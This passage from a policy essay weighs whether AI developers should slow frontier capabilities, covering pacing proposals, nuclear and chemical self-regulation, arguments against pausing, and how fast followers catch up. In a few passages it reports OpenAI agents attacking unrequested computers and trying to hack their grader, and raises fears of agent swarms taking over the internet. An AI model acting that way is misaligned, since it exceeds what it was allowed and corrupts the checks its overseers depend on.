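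A law of that kind would mostly govern release. His November proposal also covers training and the use of models inside companies, so it addresses the stage at which capabilities grow. Developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed third parties would test it. The proposal would also require evaluators inside the companies and a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors. The authorities could block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This is the closest the proposal comes to a legal duty to keep capabilities behind alignment.

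Anthropic has begun to apply some of these principles to itself. According to InfoCom, it is trying a waiting period of 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. A company would have good reason to choose the shorter period if it believed its rivals would never have to wait.

Amodei doesn't think lawsuits can replace such rules, though he wants even companies that comply with the new law to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this passage in thezvi, agrees that liability isn't enough by itself. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it is worth, so the threat of damages stops growing once the possible harm is large enough to bankrupt it.

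Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for standards that developers would share. One would limit how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities, and those limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own capabilities improve. The other would require a developer to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They wanted the test at the first threshold to be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

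They suggested measuring capabilities partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and decided to publish its own figures over time. Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested shared measures of progress eight days earlier, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

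Both proposals would make further progress conditional on better safeguards, and Amodei welcomed the publication of perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure. The main difference, as Diario TI observes, is who decides. OpenAI's leaders gave governments no specific role, and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the standards. They did write that how far AI should exceed human intelligence is a question for society, and their post doesn't rule out legislation. But without a checker or a penalty, shared standards don't solve the problem OpenAI itself described, that a cautious company doesn't know what its rivals are doing.

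Some lawmakers think Amodei's proposed law would be too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, and Casar answered Amodei's essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Supporters of binding rules include both people who want development to continue more carefully and people who want to ban superintelligent AI.

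### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Other industries have tried to police themselves after disasters, and the favorite example among supporters of self-policing is American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise the industry's safety standards, and all of them joined. Joseph Rees studied how it worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

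INPO sends a team to each plant every year or two. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, spends about two weeks watching operators work and looking for weaknesses. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but in the years Rees studied, its president showed them at a yearly meeting of all the companies' chief executives. Each company was named, so executives whose plants had done badly had to sit there while their peers saw the results.

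Nuclear plant operators faced financial and regulatory pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer required its members to belong to INPO and considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, could also shut a plant down. Rees thought INPO had greatly improved nuclear safety but depended on the regulator behind it.

His account of Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, shows why. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987, the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the company's top executives left soon afterwards. Peer inspection had found the problem early, but the company made serious changes only after the government closed the plant.

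The title of Rees's book refers to the nuclear companies' shared fate. Another serious accident anywhere might have turned the public against every nuclear plant in the country, so each company had a selfish reason to care about the others' safety. AI companies may be in a similar position, because one company's model can lead to restrictions on another's. In 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic suspended them for several weeks. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release, as Nolan reports.

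Nuclear power was an easier case in other ways. Most of the companies were regional monopolies, so they could share what they learned without helping a rival. INPO asked its members to run their existing plants better, which was often good for business in the long run because safer plants tend to break down less and sell more electricity. Pacing, however, means that AI companies give up some of the progress they are competing over.

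### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Chemical companies were in a similar position after December 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the main American trade association for chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to principles and codes of practice covering matters such as pollution, transport and accident prevention. They reported their own progress to the association. In the programme's first decade, the association did not require outside inspectors to confirm these reports and expelled nobody for falling short.

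In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether this worked. They used the government's register of toxic releases to follow about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, only some of which were in the programme. King and Lenox weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same part of the industry, so that a large plant would not look worse merely because it produced more.

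King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme's members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. But companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture.

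Later studies of the programme had mixed results. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger followed about 3,300 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies' choice to join. They estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. But in a companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that it cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%.

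A plausible explanation is that accidents are expensive and visible, so a company gains from preventing them even if nobody enforces the code. Much pollution is harder to see, and cutting it may bring the company little benefit. If AI companies behave similarly, voluntary standards should do more to prevent embarrassing incidents than to slow the growth of capabilities, because slowing down costs more and is harder for outsiders to see.

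Nuclear operators faced outside inspection, and a bad result could cost them money or bring in the regulator. Chemical companies in the programme faced neither inspection nor expulsion during the years King and Lenox studied. The nuclear operators were also fewer and more alike, and mostly didn't compete with each other. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. They count against the strongest version of the claim that only binding rules work, since the industry itself did much of INPO's daily work. But they offer little support for voluntary standards without inspections or penalties.

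### Rules that companies can game or write

Binding rules can also fail, because a company can satisfy a rule's wording without serving its purpose. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports, but he doesn't know how to specify one that xAI or Meta, or even Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, would find difficult to game. He notes on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and keeps another as its actual policy. He thinks the reports are valuable when companies accept the spirit of the exercise, but when they don't, the best outcome may be that readers notice.

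The reply is to rely less on companies' own reports. Amodei's proposal includes outside tests and the power to block a model, and Mowshowitz strongly supports independent audits of the reports. He still asks who would choose the auditors and decide what is good enough. Peach Bottom suggests that the power to block a model matters even if officials seldom use it, because a company takes criticism more seriously when a regulator can close its plant.

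Critics also suspect that the leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves, a form of regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that rules aimed at developers who can afford "armies of lawyers" would let those developers shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly argues that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

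Anthropic's answer is to exempt smaller companies. Under its June framework, the rules would apply only to a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that builds products on another company's model would be well below these thresholds. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use a revenue threshold of $500 million, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether this threshold spares them the burden of compliance.

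The exemption also becomes harder to defend over time. According to The Decoder, Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power in future, and wants to review the thresholds at least once a year and eventually base them on capabilities. If a small company can build a dangerous model, exempting it leaves that model outside the rule, while covering it imposes costs that a large rival can absorb more easily. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by paying for small developers' tests or making tests cheaper, but they can't avoid it by choosing a better revenue threshold.

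## The case against holding capabilities back

Many people who object to holding capabilities back agree that AI could be dangerous, but think delay could make it more dangerous. Even Amodei, who now wants to slow down, thinks earlier calls for a slowdown were premature.

### Researchers need capable systems to study

Nobody could study how language models mislead people until language models existed. *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more*, a 2022 post, gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. When someone asked it about a subject it had no information on, it produced confident nonsense. This gave alignment researchers a simple case of something like deception to work on. It also gave capabilities researchers a reason to care, since a question-answering system is little use if people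 can't trust the answers. The post also describes an earlier decision to give up research on AI strategy because every conclusion depended on guesses about what AGI would look like.

Amodei similarly thinks that proposals to slow down in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Another opponent of a pause argued in 2023 that alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study before GPT-3 came out in 2020, and that much of their theory from those years had proved irrelevant. This critic expected that a pause would bring those conditions back, and that false ideas would survive because no experiment could refute them.

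By September 2026 Amodei thought the situation was totally different, and he called current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Researchers can keep studying such behaviour during a pause, because they would still have the existing models. So the need for capable systems to study is a weaker reason to keep advancing capabilities now than it was in 2023.

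Soares replies more generally that once developers are close to dangerous systems, little time will remain to use what they learn. He expects several groups to make the same discoveries at about the same time, and researchers to publish most of the critical ideas before they think of keeping them secret. More people and money will go into alignment by then, but he doubts that they can make up for the lost years.

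He illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four separate problems that take 25 years each, however many people are available, because each step within a problem depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Capabilities work that brings AGI forward by two years is then fatal, even if it allows researchers to complete all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

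Amodei's forecast gives some support to Soares. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like OpenAI's could be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, the period when models are capable enough to be worth studying but not yet very dangerous may last only a few years. AI systems could make that period more productive by doing alignment research themselves. But Anthropic's supervision experiment is weak evidence that they can speed up the slow conceptual work in Soares's model, because people set the problem in that experiment.

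### Progress can build up during a pause

Computing power may keep growing while developers hold back, so capabilities could jump when they start again. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year, and developers stop for two years. When they resume, they can immediately train a model with four times as much computing power as before. Without the pause, they would have trained that model on the same date, but a year earlier they would also have trained one with twice the original computing power. The pause therefore doesn't delay the larger model, and researchers lose the year they would have had to study the intermediate one.

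The 2022 post made this argument for doing capabilities research early, while limited computing power and a limited understanding of the brain still slowed it down. One commenter replied that the argument works only if something other than capabilities research determines when AGI arrives. In the example above, computing power alone determines that. If developers also need new algorithms and stop looking for them, the pause does delay the more powerful model. The commenter thought algorithms were the main obstacle, and that the chips of 2022 could already support superhuman AGI once somebody found the right algorithms. In that case, doing capabilities research early only brings AGI forward, which leaves alignment researchers a few years less to work.

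Another commenter asked, using made-up numbers, whether it would be better to have ten years to work on alignment, with the right kind of AI system available only for the last two, or six years with it available throughout. Under Soares's model, the ten years would be better, because the slow problems need time more than they need examples. Someone who thinks theory is nearly useless without a system to test it on would choose the six.

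More recent evidence comes from METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR as confident that the acceleration of late 2025 did not come from faster growth in training compute. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If METR is right, research matters a great deal, and a pause that stopped it would cause a real delay. But AI now does part of that research, and it runs on the same chips. Developers who kept buying chips during a pause could run many more AI researchers when it ended, which would make the jump in capabilities larger.

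Diminishing returns could make the jump smaller. Noahpinion describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. If so, a developer with four times the computing power would make much less than four times the progress.

The danger of a jump also depends on how a pause ends. Supporters of international limits answered in 2023 that they wanted limits to stay until developers could show that a system was safe, and had never proposed a temporary stop after which every restriction would be removed at once. The think tank IFP has proposed another form of pacing that would begin only if automated AI research passed a danger threshold. Companies would then have incentives to move computing power and staff from the risky research to safety work, or to running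 models for customers and building new applications. The extra chips would still exist, but companies would be less free to put them all into one training run if customers had come to rely on those chips. Stored-up progress is therefore a serious objection to a short pause with a fixed end date, but a weaker one to gradual pacing.

### The careful developers drop out and the careless ones lead

Anthropic has long used this argument to explain its existence. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, the company wrote that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. If the most careful company stops, the remaining frontier developers are less careful on average, and the world loses the safety research that the company would have done on its newest models.

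Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. He rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The US government's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how little stopping one company can achieve. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Anthropic said that rival systems could already reproduce the weakness that had prompted the order. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but it may still be true.

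One difficulty with the argument that the safest developer should lead is that every developer can make it. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* suggests that the leaders of the top AI companies don't trust one another with the power of very capable AI, and that each thinks only he can handle it well. If each speeds up to keep the others from leading, they create much of the race they cite as their reason for speeding up. Outsiders would need independent evidence that one developer is much safer than the rest before accepting its claim to the lead.

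The argument is also mainly against one company or country stopping alone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads Amodei as objecting to a pause by Anthropic or the United States that China does not join. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks, and that there would be ways to manage China if it were the only worry. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that every relevant party joined. If Amodei would still oppose that, his fear of authoritarian states can't be the reason.

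Enforcing a pause on everyone carries its own danger. The 2023 critic of a pause estimated a 30 to 40% chance of tyranny if international limits on AI worked, assuming they would very likely need some form of global government. The critic estimated only a 1 to 2% chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment. An opponent replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had mostly worked without producing a world dictatorship, and that a treaty with inspections is very different from a global body with its own military powers. The comparison also depends heavily on the low estimate for misalignment. Someone who put that risk at 20%, for example, might accept some danger of tyranny to reduce it.

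### Insiders have no mandate

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, some people will die because of a delay of a year or two. A small group of employees and executives, most of them in the same few companies, would have made that decision for those people and their governments.

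Keeping powerful models within a small group also gives that group more power. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that limits on access concentrate control over AI in a few companies and leave the public with less transparency and competition.

Insiders also decide for everyone when they keep advancing capabilities, and people who never agreed to the risks have to bear them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Amodei agrees that society must have a say in how people use AI, and argues that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. That is a good reason for insiders to slow down while others decide, but it doesn't give them the right to decide when the slowdown should end.

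### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks Anthropic calls for caution in order to get rules that favour Anthropic. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. He also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

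Sacks does not object to voluntary restraint. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026 and Altman agreed, Sacks told them to "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his post at length. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow it down without anyone's permission. He saw no need to suspend antitrust law for them or to have evaluators police competitors behind the frontier. He also thought slowing down was good business, since customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to huge lawsuits.

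This advice is limited because two companies can slow the frontier only while they are ahead. Sacks's point about good business is more persuasive, and suggests that companies will do some of this work without a law requiring it, at least where a safer model is also a better product.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) also warns that audits would burden start-ups more than large companies. But it argues that Meta is the competitor with the most to lose, because Meta releases open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The column estimates that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and predicts that they will catch up unless the government prevents it. It also questions whether evaluators would be independent, since some of Anthropic's early investors fund groups that campaign for AI safety.

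Some of these complaints have answers. One objection in the column was that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability, but in November he wrote that new rules should not weaken it. His proposed exemption for smaller companies would spare many start-ups the cost of audits. But Sacks said, in an Axios article that Ya Libnan reprinted, that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. According to the article, safety advocates worry about small models too, particularly ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

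Meta is far too large to qualify for the exemption. It can afford audits, but a rule requiring developers to monitor or withdraw a released model would be very hard to apply once thousands of people have copied the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that safeguards can make open release more secure, and supports openness in advanced AI where developers can manage the risks responsibly. Supporters of open models might accept that principle but still fear that officials, advised by Meta's competitors, would never find the risks manageable.

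Self-interest and sincere concern can also coexist. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, believes that Amodei is motivated by safety, but points out that slower progress would also relieve several business problems caused by rapid improvement. The evidence from the stock market is ambiguous. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's share prospectus warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Yet its shares rose by about 7% on the day its training delay became news. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the delay.

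### The danger may be overstated

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected its largest effects to take decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and users have to change how they work. They argued that if AI is this kind of technology, drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse.

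Slow adoption gives less protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that restrictions on developers are a brittle defence because they rely on a single barrier. Limits on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are only a few months behind the frontier. To keep the restrictions working, governments would have to limit open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps even the movement of researchers between countries. A discovery that made training much cheaper could still make the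 restrictions ineffective.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend the effort on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Software that finds security flaws faster than any human has been freely available for years, and defenders have used it to repair their own systems. Governments could pay for similar work in schools, hospitals and power grids, and could improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work no matter who built the attacker's model. They admit that the early internet was dangerous for a time, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that limiting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. They also consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure, which could give defenders more time to prepare.

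*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may be gradual at first and still differ from those of earlier technologies. But it doesn't conclude that developers should slow down. It favors keeping the United States in control of AI's direction, and warns against slowing defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up their offensive ones.

The OpenAI agents' attack in July 2026 is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor than misuse, because no malicious user had asked for it. Better defences at the target could still have helped, and by Amodei's account nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But a developer also has to find out why its agents attacked and whether they would do it again. Delaying the next training run gives the developer time to investigate, even if a rival will have equally capable agents a few months later.

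## How few these people are and how much of the pace they control

If rivals will have equally capable models a few months later, insiders at one company can't delay much by themselves. Holding capabilities back works only if insiders are few enough to agree with one another and AI progress slows when they hold back. Estimates of how far other developers trail the leaders are fairly good, but estimates of how many insiders there are remain rough.

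### Counting the insiders

The most detailed count of people who work on AI safety, from September 2025, found the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers in technical research, which includes alignment, and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The total in 2022 was about 400. The count's author looked for organisations that focus on AI safety, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated each one's staff from its website.

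This method can both undercount and overcount. Readers pointed out that it misses academics who work on alignment without calling it AI safety, as well as many Chinese groups. A member of one research centre said it had about 18 technical staff, while the count listed ten. But the list also includes the organisation Apart Research twice. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online overview of the field, repeats the total of about 1,100 and also cites a wider estimate by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at major AI companies and universities.

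The 2025 count includes 90 technical safety researchers at frontier companies, about 15% of its technical total. It lists 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The real number is probably higher, because the count puts all of Anthropic's researchers under interpretability and the company also does other kinds of alignment research.

Outsiders have even less evidence about what share of the companies' research staff as a whole works on safety. The signatures on the July 2026 statement can't show this share, because some signatories are not researchers and nobody knows how many researchers chose not to sign.

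According to figures published by Anthropic and reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6% of the computing power that the company used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety. In the part of this research that AI systems drove, the share was about 12%. The share of staff working on safety could be quite different, because a few people training a large model can use more computing power than many people running small alignment experiments.

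None of these figures is a count of people who understand both capabilities and alignment, and researchers have no agreed test for that. An engineer who keeps large training runs going may know little about why alignment methods fail, and an alignment theorist may never have trained a large model. People who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback do both kinds of work, but a count based on employers or job titles may miss them. The figures are consistent with a few hundred people who understand both, or a few thousand.

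Even a few hundred people are too many to keep a secret. If 300 people each have a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that they all do is only about 5%. A pledge to refuse capabilities work is less fragile, because one person who breaks it can't train a frontier model alone. How much the others' refusal achieves depends on the company's other resources.

### Companies and computing power

A much smaller group decides how fast each company goes, and only a few companies are at the front. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) compared their best models on Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose between two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494, OpenAI 1,481 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek 1,424. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to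 DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

Arena measures which answers people like, so it may miss large differences on long technical tasks. Still, its results fit poorly with David Sacks's view that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly. Amodei himself writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". If he is right, a private understanding between two chief executives would leave out several developers that could soon take their companies' place.

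These developers all have a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that this is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Researchers also need computing power to test which ideas work at scale, and AI companies use more of it for experiments than for anything else.

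This limits what a researcher can achieve by refusing. A company with enough chips can look for someone else to test the same idea. But companies clearly think researchers matter, because they pay them so much. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If this is right, no small group of inventors could stop progress by refusing to take part. A useful idea can still go unnoticed, as chain-of-thought prompting did, but this is less likely once thousands of researchers, along with AI systems, are looking for improvements.

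### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It combines many test results into one index of capability. To measure the gap on each day, it takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

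This comparison favors the followers. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from resampled test results, and it counts an open model as having caught up with an older model if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these calculations. If the open model's main score has to be higher, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.60. That was above the 150.00 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, but below the 153.45 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old.

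Other measures give similar or longer lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch AI also says its four-month figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

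The lag matters somewhat in practice, not just on tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open model that alarmed investors in January 2025, for economically valuable work. They think the more recent open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that have brought Anthropic its revenue.

Chinese developers have been further behind on average. According to Epoch AI, their models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. This average covers a longer period than the four-month figure, and some of the best open models in those years were American. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said the gap may be widening. Moonshot's near-tie with GPT-6 Astra on one index in November 2026 points the other way, but it is only one result.

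### How methods spread

Followers learn some things from public sources, such as academic papers and open models. They also learn by hiring people who have worked for the leaders and through gossip among researchers. Even when a company publishes little, the news that something is possible can be enough to make others look for a way to do it.

Followers have often needed less than a year to match or nearly match a leading AI system. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls the first really capable open reasoning model. Open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

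Copying a model takes time even when the method is known. Epoch AI points out that a developer who learned every detail of a rival's model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. In practice, followers also have to work out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of the research.

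Followers can also train on answers from a leader's model, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar capabilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. A much smaller model can't learn everything the larger one can do. DeepSeek's R1 scored 72% on a test of difficult science questions, while a model with 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained using R1 scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34%.

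A leader can make distillation harder by offering its best model only to selected customers. It has less control over what former employees remember.

### How long the frontier would stand still

How much the leading developers could delay progress by stopping depends on their followers. As a simple bound rather than a forecast, suppose all the leaders stopped on the same day, while followers four months behind kept improving as fast as the leaders had. After four months, the followers would reach the point where the leaders stopped. The frontier would then start moving again and stay four months behind where it would have been.

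More generally, suppose the leaders stop, and the followers are *g* months behind and improve at *s* times the leaders' old speed. The frontier starts moving again after *g*/*s* months. From then on, the frontier *t* months after the stop is *g* + (1 − *s*)*t* months behind where it would have been if the leaders had continued.

| Followers' lag | Followers' speed | Frontier moves again after | Total delay after two years |
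|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Same as the leaders' | 4 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | Half the leaders' | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | Same as the leaders' | 7 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | Half the leaders' | 14 months | 19 months |

Over two years, the followers' speed matters much more than how far behind they start. There is good reason to expect followers who copy to slow down, because they will run out of things to copy. Epoch AI argues that copying methods and distilling models mainly help a developer catch up, and that to overtake the leaders it has to find its own improvements. Epoch doubts that developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can find improvements faster than the leaders do.

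However, the slowdown may come only after the followers catch up. If the leaders stop training but keep selling access to their existing models, followers can keep distilling them. The frontier might then start moving again after four months, as before, but at half speed. After two years, the delay would be 14 months.

Followers could also speed up. Some employees of the leading companies would want to continue the work and could join a rival, bringing knowledge of which experiments succeeded and which failed. Investors might move their money too, and followers could rent computing power that the leaders no longer needed. If all this raised the followers' speed to 1.25 times the leaders' old speed, the frontier would start advancing again after a little over three months. Sixteen months after the leaders stopped, it would be as far along as if they had continued.

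The bound also assumes that every leader stops. If one company stops alone, the delay lasts only until its closest rival catches up, which may take weeks. If all the leaders stop but their followers don't slow down, four to seven months is still well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. For a delay that long, the followers would have to take longer to catch up or stop too.

### What automated research does to insiders' leverage

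Anthropic reports that Claude now does a large part of the company's research, which this section has so far treated as work done by people. Outsiders can't fully check this account. Claude writes over 80% of the company's merged code. With Claude's help, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

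In September Anthropic added a measure of who directs the work. It used internal records such as Slack messages to rate tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude either led or worked closely with a person in more than 90% of the work.

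Much of the work still depends on people. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy, finding a problem, solving it and putting the solution into use without human involvement. Claude leads 26% of the work but may account for less of the progress, because the remaining tasks may decide whether a project succeeds. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at the company. Writing code faster therefore helps only as far as people can keep up with reviewing it.

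Claude is getting better at some of the judgments that people still make. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the suggestion of the best model from November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For the best model from April 2026, the figure was 64%. Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher's choice could be improved on, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than researchers in general.

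METR, an outside reviewer, has found Anthropic's evidence on automation thin before. Its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report recommended larger surveys with better questions (METR, 2026). METR said that on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. So Anthropic's figures could be too low as well as too high.

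When AI automates part of research, a walkout by insiders still removes the same share of a company's output, but those who stay can produce more. Suppose a company has 100 researchers who spend a tenth of their time choosing directions and checking results, and the rest on work that AI agents learn to do. With enough computing power, the 100 researchers can now direct ten times as much research as before. If 90 of them then refuse to continue, the company loses 90% of its output, as it would have before automation. But the ten who remain can direct as much research as all 100 used to do, so the walkout returns the company to its old pace instead of cutting it to a tenth of that pace.

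Anthropic expects that with substantially automated research, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Fewer people would then have to agree to hold capabilities back, and a small group can discuss a decision more easily. If ten people directed the research and all refused to continue, the work would stop, at least until the company found others who could replace them. But the company can also choose ten people more carefully than a hundred, and it has a reason to choose people who are unlikely to refuse.

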